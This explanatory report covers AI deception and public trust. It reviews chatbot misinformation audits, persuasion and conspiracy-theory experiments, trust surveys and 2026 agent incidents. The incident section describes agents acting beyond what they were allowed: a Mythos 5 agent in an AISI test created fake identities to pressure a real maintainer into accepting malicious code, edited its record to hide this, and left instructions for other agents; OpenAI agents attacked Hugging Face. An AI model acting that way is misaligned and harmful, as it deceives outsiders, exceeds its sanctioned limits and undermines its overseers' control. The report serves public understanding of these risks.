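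- In the same month Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and Chinese ones 53%. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves a user uninformed but does not give them a new false belief.
- A study covered in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) found that four chatbots cited state-controlled media such as RT or CGTN in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. A citation of this kind is not necessarily an error, since an answer might quote RT to report what the Russian government claims.

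A propagandist can do all of this without stolen model weights. A model can work exactly as its developer intended and still repeat a lie from a website, so a user who catches a chatbot repeating a Kremlin story has little reason to suspect tampering. A sudden change in one company's chatbot answers, while its competitors' answers stayed the same, would be better evidence of tampering.

### Agents that tried to deceive real people

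The chatbots in these cases only answered questions. An agent can also open accounts and write to strangers, and in July 2026 one did so without anybody asking it to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

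In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real free software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

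AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The agent used false identities to try to complete its task. This makes the case more relevant to misaligned models than the earlier experiment in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to pursue a goal at all costs. It is also one of the few cases in which a model tried to mislead a real person who did not know about the test.

The conditions were unusual, though. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. AISI's technical report, quoted on Willison's blog, adds that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing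 with real people.

The numbers are also a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but the runs were not independent, because one agent's misconduct made further misconduct easier. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

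The intrusion at Hugging Face in the same month involved far more agents but less deception of people. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its internal data, and said it did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been testing, were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), chief executive Clément Delangue called the attack "very weird and unprecedented".

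Hugging Face found no sign that anyone, including the agents, had tampered with the models it offers to the public. This is the most important finding for public deception because altered copies could have reached the public through any newspaper or council that downloaded them.

### When the public finds out

Very few people ever dealt with the agents in these tests, so any loss of public trust over them comes from the disclosure, and how it is made probably matters. xAI explained the South Africa episode within about a day, and OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model after three days. Both had little choice, because users were already sharing the evidence. Agents leave much less public evidence, so the company or the victim can often decide when to disclose what happened.

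The Medicare portal case took much longer. An AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, the government learned of it on 10 September (84 days after the access), and an apology followed on 6 October (110 days after).

The weeks before the discovery suggest poor monitoring, since nobody could report the incident until someone had noticed it. The time between the discovery and 10 September, at least ten days and possibly as many as 40, was due to choice or procedure, whatever the legal deadline. An investigator might have needed some of that time to find out what the agent had done. But a patient who reads about the case in October may reasonably wonder what else has happened since June that nobody has disclosed.

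The dates do not show whether the agent saw any patient's records or whether anyone received false information. If neither happened, the case is evidence of weak control over agents and slow reporting, but does not directly involve deception. It could still make people less willing to believe a message from Medicare, particularly if fraudsters send emails about the incident.

Quick disclosure does not guarantee a good reception either. AISI published a frank account of its mistakes, including its failure to monitor the agents while they worked, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. But *AI agents went rogue again*, in *Scientific American*, reports that AISI declined the magazine's interview requests. AISI's reputation matters more than most because the public relies on it to find dangerous behaviour in other people's models. If readers conclude that AISI cannot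 control the models it tests, they may also be less likely to trust a sound AISI report that a model is safe.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Such inquiries can give the public an account that does not depend on the company's word.

### Which failures come to light

A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes every incident can easily look worse than one that does neither, because its list of incidents will be longer. Ranking developers by their known incidents would therefore partly reward those that monitor their agents least carefully. AISI's report avoids some of this problem by giving the total number of runs, so readers can see that most went as planned. Full Fact's trial found 39 major errors in five months, but this is a count, not a rate.

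Public failures also have more witnesses. Grok posted its remarks about Hitler on a social network where anyone could copy them. If a private assistant had said the same things to a few thousand people, some would have complained, but each complaint would have been one person's word against the company's. Sadeghi similarly says that propaganda in chatbots leaves no post for a fact-checker to flag and no record of how many people saw it.

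Audits can examine some of these private answers, but only on subjects the auditors choose. NewsGuard looks for well-known falsehoods and finds many. The EBU's journalists asked about the pope, tariffs and the World Cup. An audit also tests a model at only one point in time. The EBU and BBC collected answers in late May and early June 2025, between the two Grok episodes, and did not test Grok.

Logs of real conversations would be the best evidence about quiet deception. Developers hold these logs and could let independent researchers study them with names removed. A researcher could search for every answer about a particular election and count the false ones. This would work for a misaligned or tampered model running on the developer's own servers, but not for a stolen copy run by a thief, because only the thief would have the logs.

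## Experiments on people: persuasion and loss of trust

In controlled experiments, AI models have changed people's views on politics and conspiracy theories, often using false claims that participants did not recognize as false. The effect on trust is less clear. People who talked to a lying model trusted AI more afterward. Newspaper readers trusted the news slightly less after taking a quiz on spotting AI-generated pictures, which they mostly failed. Most of the experiments took place in paid online surveys, where people had agreed to give their attention.

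### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position on one of 707 issues, in areas such as housing, immigration and health. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across set-ups, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation.

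GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when people talked to it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A compromised assistant would have this advantage because its users already talk to it, whereas most propaganda comes as posts and articles.

The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to what the researchers knew about each person added less than one point, which supports the sceptics' view that personalised propaganda is less of a threat than people fear.

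Training also made a large difference. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The hardest part for a propagandist to copy might be collecting tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion.

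The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to check 466,769 claims and found that 81% were accurate. The checking model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version and made considerably more false claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

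This part of the study bears most directly on misaligned models, because the models were told to give high-quality facts and produced more falsehoods. It resembles El and Zou's result, in which training a model to please an audience sometimes made it invent figures. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. That test was fairly weak, since the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the rest of the data agree with it. After accounting for how many claims a model made, the researchers found no sign that false claims made it more persuasive.

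### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader, because a persuasive AI message may still be no better than what a campaign's staff could write. The four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

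All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The table shows the average change in opinion that each group produced, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

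| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

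In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for that charity for seven years. People who talked to them gave about 7 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The sums were small, but the result shows that the AI could change people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

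Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to a drop in the number of factual claims, from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across the groups.

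The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a new total of only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. Each claim a human debater made was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because it was better chosen.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This suggests that users can't be relied on to catch a compromised assistant by themselves. Participants couldn't check 37 claims during a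 14-minute typed conversation, and someone asking an assistant about a tax rule probably wouldn't check the answer either.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

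A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change many people's politics for long. But a regular user of an assistant might hear the same slant every week, and these experiments did not test whether repetition makes the effect last. Even a temporary effect could matter if someone believes a false claim about a candidate until they vote, or one about a medicine until they decide whether to take it.

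### A model that argues for conspiracy theories

A model can often find true arguments for either side of a political question such as housing policy, but arguing honestly for something false is harder. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training, as a thief could do with stolen weights. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered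 it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance.

On average, then, the truth gave the model no advantage, but it did give one among the people who changed their minds most. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

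Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. The researchers then told it to use only accurate arguments. In the last experiment, they tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
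|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief in it. A capable model can therefore resist such a request.

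Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements. For example, a model could list every delay in an official inquiry, with each sentence passing a fact-check, and leave the reader to conclude that there was a cover-up.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not make a model more persuasive about politics. The likely reason for the difference is that a model has enough true material to argue about housing policy without lying, but soon runs out when arguing that the moon landings were faked. Even when a model argued for such a falsehood, lying more did not always help. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet Claude was at least as persuasive.

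In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting, even where they had changed people's beliefs. When Claude argued for a theory, for example, the share rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may be reluctant to risk embarrassment by posting something that might be false. Such reluctance would limit how far a deceptive assistant's claims spread, but it would also make the deception harder to detect, because people who believed a false claim might never mention it in public.

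### Trust in a model that has lied

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how much they trusted generative AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust rose by 0.52 points among people whose model had argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those whose model had argued against it. Participants also rated the model arguing for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, probably because they had picked theories they half believed, so the model was agreeing with them. Sycophantic assistants, which also tend to agree with users, would have the same advantage.

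The difference between the two groups is too small to rely on. It was only marginal when the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, and one passage of the paper, which combines all four experiments, contradicts the abstract by reporting slightly higher trust among people who heard the case against the theory. The rise in trust among people who heard the case for the theory is more important, because it happened even though about a quarter of the claims the model made to them were false. Part of the rise may simply come from having an interesting conversation with an AI, since the experiments had no comparison group without one.

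Trust also seemed to make people easier to persuade. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the model argued. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which suggests that experience and trust have different effects. A deceptive assistant that gains trust in one conversation may have more influence in the next, though the researchers did not test this.

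Participants gave their trust ratings before they learned that the model had misled them. The researchers then told those who had heard the case for the theory that they had been misled, and had a model correct the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

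This is encouraging evidence that people can recover from a deception, but the conditions were close to ideal. Everyone received a correction within minutes, and it addressed the specific claims they had heard. After a real incident, a developer might not know what its assistant had told each user, and many users would never read a correction. A thief running a stolen copy would have no reason to issue one.

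People accepted the correction from another AI conversation immediately after learning that an AI had deceived them, so they can't have become completely unwilling to believe AI, at least within the experiment. But they may have relied on the researchers who arranged the correction rather than on the model. To learn how much discovering the deception damages trust, researchers would need to ask the same trust question after the correction, and preferably again some weeks later.

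### Doubt after a deepfake

In an early experiment on deepfakes, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether a fake could reduce trust even if people did not believe it. They used a video made by BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele, in which a fake Barack Obama crudely insults Donald Trump. The original then shows Peele speaking the words and warning viewers about such fakes.

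In a representative sample of 2,005 people in the UK, one group watched a four-second clip of the insult, another watched the first 26 seconds of the video, and a third watched the whole video, including the part that reveals the trick. The researchers asked participants whether Obama had ever insulted Trump in this way and how much they trusted news on social media.

The short versions did not make people more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick warn of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share.

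The experiment supports the beginning of this spiral better than the rest. The researchers randomly assigned people to videos, so the difference in uncertainty must come from the videos. But they did not randomly assign uncertainty itself, and they measured trust only after the video, so they can't rule out that people who already distrusted social media were more likely to answer "don't know". The experiment also had no group that saw no video, so it can't show whether the clips made people more uncertain or the full version made them more confident by explaining the trick.

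The headline on their summary is also broader than the experiment, which asked only about news on social media. Chadwick (2020) wrote in *New article* that editors at *The Washington Post* changed the headline just before publication without consulting him, and that their version somewhat misrepresented the findings.

The result does not mean that people are generally hard to fool, because the researchers deliberately asked about the least believable line in the video as a strict test. A former president crudely insulting his successor is easier to doubt than a slightly wrong death toll or a plausible quotation. The later experiments on AI conversations suggest that people easily accept such ordinary falsehoods, so a compromised model could mislead many more people than this video did.

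### Testing the liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron predicted that guilty politicians would benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant read a report or watched a video about one of four real political scandals. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake. The researchers then asked participants how much they supported the politician.

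Some of the statements stressed how difficult it had become to know what was true, while others blamed political opponents and the media to rally the politician's supporters. Both kinds increased support, across party lines, for politicians whose scandals people had read about. Calling the story fake helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent, and at least as much as a simple denial.

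If a plain denial works nearly as well, part of the gain comes from denying the charge at all, which politicians did long before deepfakes. The experiments gave mixed results on whether participants came to doubt the scandal. Some people may have believed the report but found an excuse to support the politician anyway.

When a scandal was shown on video, people mostly still held the politician responsible when the politician claimed it was fake. The exception was in one of the two video experiments, where attacking opponents helped to discredit the scandal. These results are some evidence against Rini's fear that recordings will stop settling disputes. But the experiments were published in February 2024, and convincing fake video has since become much easier to make. People who now see fakes every week might be less likely to believe a genuine recording.

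The weakness of written reports is more relevant to AI assistants, because they mostly produce text. A developer that falsely disowned a published conversation with its assistant would be closer to the politician facing a written report than to the one caught on video. The experiments don't show that a company would benefit in the same way, since it has no party supporters to rally.

Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media as well, but generally found no such effect. A politician can apparently escape some of the blame for one story without making people trust journalism less. But the experiments measured responses to a single claim, and people who hear such claims for years might respond differently.

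### Readers who turned to a trusted newspaper

Distrust caused by fakes might lead people to give up on news or to value a source that checks its stories. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested these possibilities with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, and could observe what many of them read afterwards.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other used similar pictures and asked in which countries they were taken. People who took the AI quiz answered 28% of the questions correctly, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Those who took the other quiz got 88% right.

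The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It also slightly reduced their trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The overall fall was very small, about 0.05 standard deviations. Trust in the newspaper fell by 0.02 points from an average of about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. An earlier version of the paper, by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) under the same title, reported an overall fall of 0.1 standard deviations.

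Readers who took the AI quiz nevertheless used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% relative to the other group's over the next three days. After the first five days, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. After five months, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

That second figure reflects a small number of people, because few readers cancelled at all. Of the roughly 6,200 subscribers followed, about 2.9% of those who took the AI quiz had cancelled after five months, compared with about 4.1% of the others, a difference of fewer than 40 people. Campante and colleagues estimate that the effect would bring the newspaper an extra €456,000 a year, but the result needs repeating. One of the researchers works for *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which would welcome such a finding.

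The explanation is reasonable, though. If fakes make every source less reliable, a newspaper that can check pictures loses less reliability than its rivals. A reader may trust it a little less and still have more reason to pay for it. A survey of trust alone would have made AI fakes seem to hurt the newspaper, when its readers were becoming more loyal.

The participants in the experiment already paid for a newspaper and trusted it highly. Someone who considers all newspapers dishonest might instead respond to the same quiz by reading less news. Another survey in February 2026, with a different and smaller sample, found no effect on concern or trust, so the effect on attitudes may fade or depend on who takes part.

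People also have to notice that AI is involved before it can affect their behaviour. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. On average, which picture they saw made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

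### Hidden and discovered deception

The experiments suggest that deception can raise trust while it remains hidden and lower it when people become aware of the problem. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that differed in much more than what the participants knew. Costello and colleagues asked Americans about trust in AI, Vaccari and Chadwick asked British people about trust in news on social media, and Campante and colleagues asked Germans about trust in particular outlets. The British and German participants had watched a fake video or failed a quiz, which gave them a reason for general caution, but they had not discovered that a source they relied on had lied to them.

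Discovering a real deception could affect trust much more. Someone whose assistant had misled her for months about her pension would have lost money, would know which company to blame, and might feel foolish for having believed the assistant. A fall of 0.02 points in trust after a three-question quiz is a poor guide to how she would react. These experiments also don't show how people would regard a ministry that had relied on a tampered model, or a developer that had let a thief take its weights.

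The people who talked to models were also mostly paid volunteers. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, they earned about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing with an unfamiliar chatbot over a policy they had not asked about. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many people a thief could reach with a stolen model, because he would have to find his own audience. They are more relevant to an assistant that people already consult.

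In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the models which side to take, so the results apply best to a stolen or tampered model. A misaligned model might choose worse arguments or contradict itself from one day to the next, and users might notice more easily. But it might also be subtler than a model told to promote a conspiracy theory.

In the German study, readers who became worried about fakes turned to a reputable newspaper they already trusted. Many people now use an AI assistant to check doubtful stories. If they react to alarming news about deepfakes in the same way, they will consult the assistant more often, and a compromised one would gain influence because people fear being deceived. Researchers could test this by giving the same quiz to regular users of AI assistants and recording whether they afterwards check stories with the assistant, with a newspaper, or not at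 all.

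## Surveys: how far people trust news and AI

Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since 2015, when the largest international survey of news audiences began measuring it. Over the past two years, people have come to use AI for information much more often, and Americans have become more hostile to it. These trends don't establish that AI is reducing trust, because surveys can't isolate a cause as an experiment can. Several of the figures also fit that explanation badly.

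### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, publishes the *Digital News Report* every year. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, most of them countries. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* puts overall trust in news at 37%. Trust fell in 29 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, and held steady or rose in the other 19. This variation suggests that national events matter a good deal, since an ugly election or a scandal at a broadcaster can lower trust in news even when AI is not involved.

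The news that people see has also changed. For the first time, more people get news from social media and video networks than from television or from news organisations' own websites and apps. The 37% are those who say they trust most news most of the time. Someone who now gets most of her news from strangers' videos might stop agreeing with that statement without trusting her newspaper any less. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says people still largely trust the news providers they know best, which fits O'Neill's point that a person can distrust journalists in general but believe her local paper.

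Few people could have lost trust in news because a chatbot misinformed them. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Since 63% did not say they trusted most news, at least 53% neither said they trusted it nor got news from a chatbot in a typical week. AI could still have affected them indirectly, because people can hear about fakes and grow suspicious without using a chatbot.

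Three of the four countries with the sharpest falls in trust are in Asia or Latin America, and parts of those regions also account for much of the growth in using chatbots for news. This overlap need not mean that chatbots lowered trust. The Reuters Institute notes that the growth came mostly in markets where people already rely more on online platforms for news. Those platforms could have both lowered trust and made people readier to try chatbots.

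### How many people get information from AI

The institute studies AI in a separate survey. Its latest edition, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. The polling company YouGov questioned 18,921 people between 14 August and 28 September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese news report. Australia, Finland and Norway were new this year, so the trends cover only the other six. The table combines figures from Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) with this year's figures from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) by Simon, one of the researchers.

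| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The figure for news understates how exposed the public is to a compromised assistant. Someone who asks about a medicine or a tax deadline probably thinks of the answer as information rather than news, but a false answer could harm her at least as much as false news. Even the figure for news has reached 12% in the US. ECO reports that this rivals the online reach of CNN or *The New York Times*.

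Many people also see AI answers without choosing to consult a chatbot. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week. A fault in the model behind those summaries could mislead people who say they would never trust a chatbot. Use of standalone assistants is fairly concentrated. ChatGPT reaches 34% of people each week, Gemini 24% and Claude 7%.

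Most people who rely on AI for information trust what it tells them. Simon reports that 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who wanted advice and 72% of those who got news from it. These figures don't show whether the answers were reliable, and journalists who checked chatbots for the EBU and BBC found many that were not.

However, people use AI more for convenience than for reliability. When asked why they use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language, but only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. An assistant caught deceiving people might therefore keep many of its users because it would be just as convenient as before, so steady use would be weak evidence that its developer had restored trust.

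Checking habits give limited protection. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this for its *Digital News Report*, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Those who clicked were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so a compromised assistant could reduce trust in a sound newspaper by calling it unreliable.

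### Users and everyone else

Survey estimates of trust in AI depend heavily on who is asked. In the *Digital News Report*, 20% of the general public trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else. These figures are consistent only if users made up about one in nine respondents, so "users" here probably means people who use chatbots for news rather than for any purpose.

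The 72% in the later survey is higher still, although it also describes people who use AI for news. Some of the difference may come from the choice of countries. The later figure also covers answers people got themselves, which they may think better of than news from chatbots in general.

Trust among users can also change because new people start using chatbots, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 100 people in a population of 1,000 use chatbots for news, the report's percentages imply that 44 of them trust news from chatbots, as do 153 of the other 900. If 100 of those non-users then start using chatbots for news, and only 17 of them trust it, trust among users drops from 44% to just over 30%, while trust among the whole population stays at about 20%. A headline about collapsing trust among chatbot users would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that people had lost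 trust.

If the people who lost trust in an assistant after a scandal stopped using it, the remaining users would be more trusting on average, and the developer could truthfully report that trust among its users had risen.

Trust in AI among people who use it gives some idea of how many users would believe a compromised assistant they already consult. Trust among the whole public is a better guide to how people would react if a ministry or newspaper announced that it had begun to rely on AI.

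### Comfort with news made by AI

The institute also asks how comfortable people feel with different ways of producing news. In 2026, 67% were comfortable with news made entirely by a journalist, and 45% with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI. Only 19% were comfortable with news made by AI with some human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI.

In the six countries with earlier data, comfort with news made entirely by AI stayed between 12% and 14% from 2024 to 2026, while comfort with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% to 64%. The rise fits the experiment in which readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* turned to their newspaper after a quiz about fakes, though the survey can't show that fear of AI caused it. Results also depend on the question asked, because people can prefer journalists to machines and still think that journalists do a poor job. Another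 of the institute's surveys found record low trust in news in the same year.

People who distrust the news do not seem to welcome AI as a replacement. Of this group, 7% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 16% of people who trust the news. Some people may distrust both institutions and new technology in general.

ECO also reports that people in the nine countries were optimistic on balance about how scientists, health workers and AI companies would use AI, but pessimistic about governments, politicians, social media companies and the news media. The pessimism was linked mainly to a belief that these groups would not use AI honestly. This suggests that some of the public's doubt is about the people using AI rather than the quality of its answers, and that a more accurate model would do little to remove that doubt.

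### Elections and the American polls

Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October 2026 and found that only 8% were using chatbots for information about the November midterm elections. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among those 50 and over.

Of those using chatbots this way, 71% wanted to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote. A slanted assistant could matter in a very close race, but most voters would never have asked it for such suggestions. The people checking rumours may be especially vulnerable, since Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots often answer incorrectly when the question contains a false premise.

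Americans' general opinion of AI is poor, but how poor depends on the question. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a survey by Bentley University and Gallup. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos.

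| Poll | Date in 2026 | Negative answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March | More harm than good in daily life | 55% |
| Bentley–Gallup | Published in July | More harm than good | Nearly 40% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September | Negative impact on society | 39% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Bad for society | 57% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Bad for them personally | 49% |

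The last two polls on AI and society differ mainly in how many people took a side. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of people called AI's impact negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. In the October ABC poll, 57% said bad and 42% said good. Among people who took a side, 78% were negative in September and 58% in October, so in one sense responses were more negative in September, despite the lower overall percentage. Reading these polls as a single series would misleadingly suggest that Americans warmed to AI in the spring and turned sharply against it in October.

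The ABC poll also shows that disliking AI's effect on society is different from distrusting its answers. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%, although younger people use chatbots more.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

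To find out whether the summer's incidents lowered trust, researchers would at least need answers to the same question from before and after them. The Reuters/Ipsos question, asked since March, comes fairly close. The 39% in September was the highest share so far, up from 36% in August. But the August poll came after the attack on Hugging Face, and chance alone could easily produce a three-point rise when each poll has a margin of error of about three points.

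People also heard other news between the two polls. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and 69% of respondents said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If opinion did worsen in September, people may have been reacting to these warnings rather than to anything an AI agent had done.

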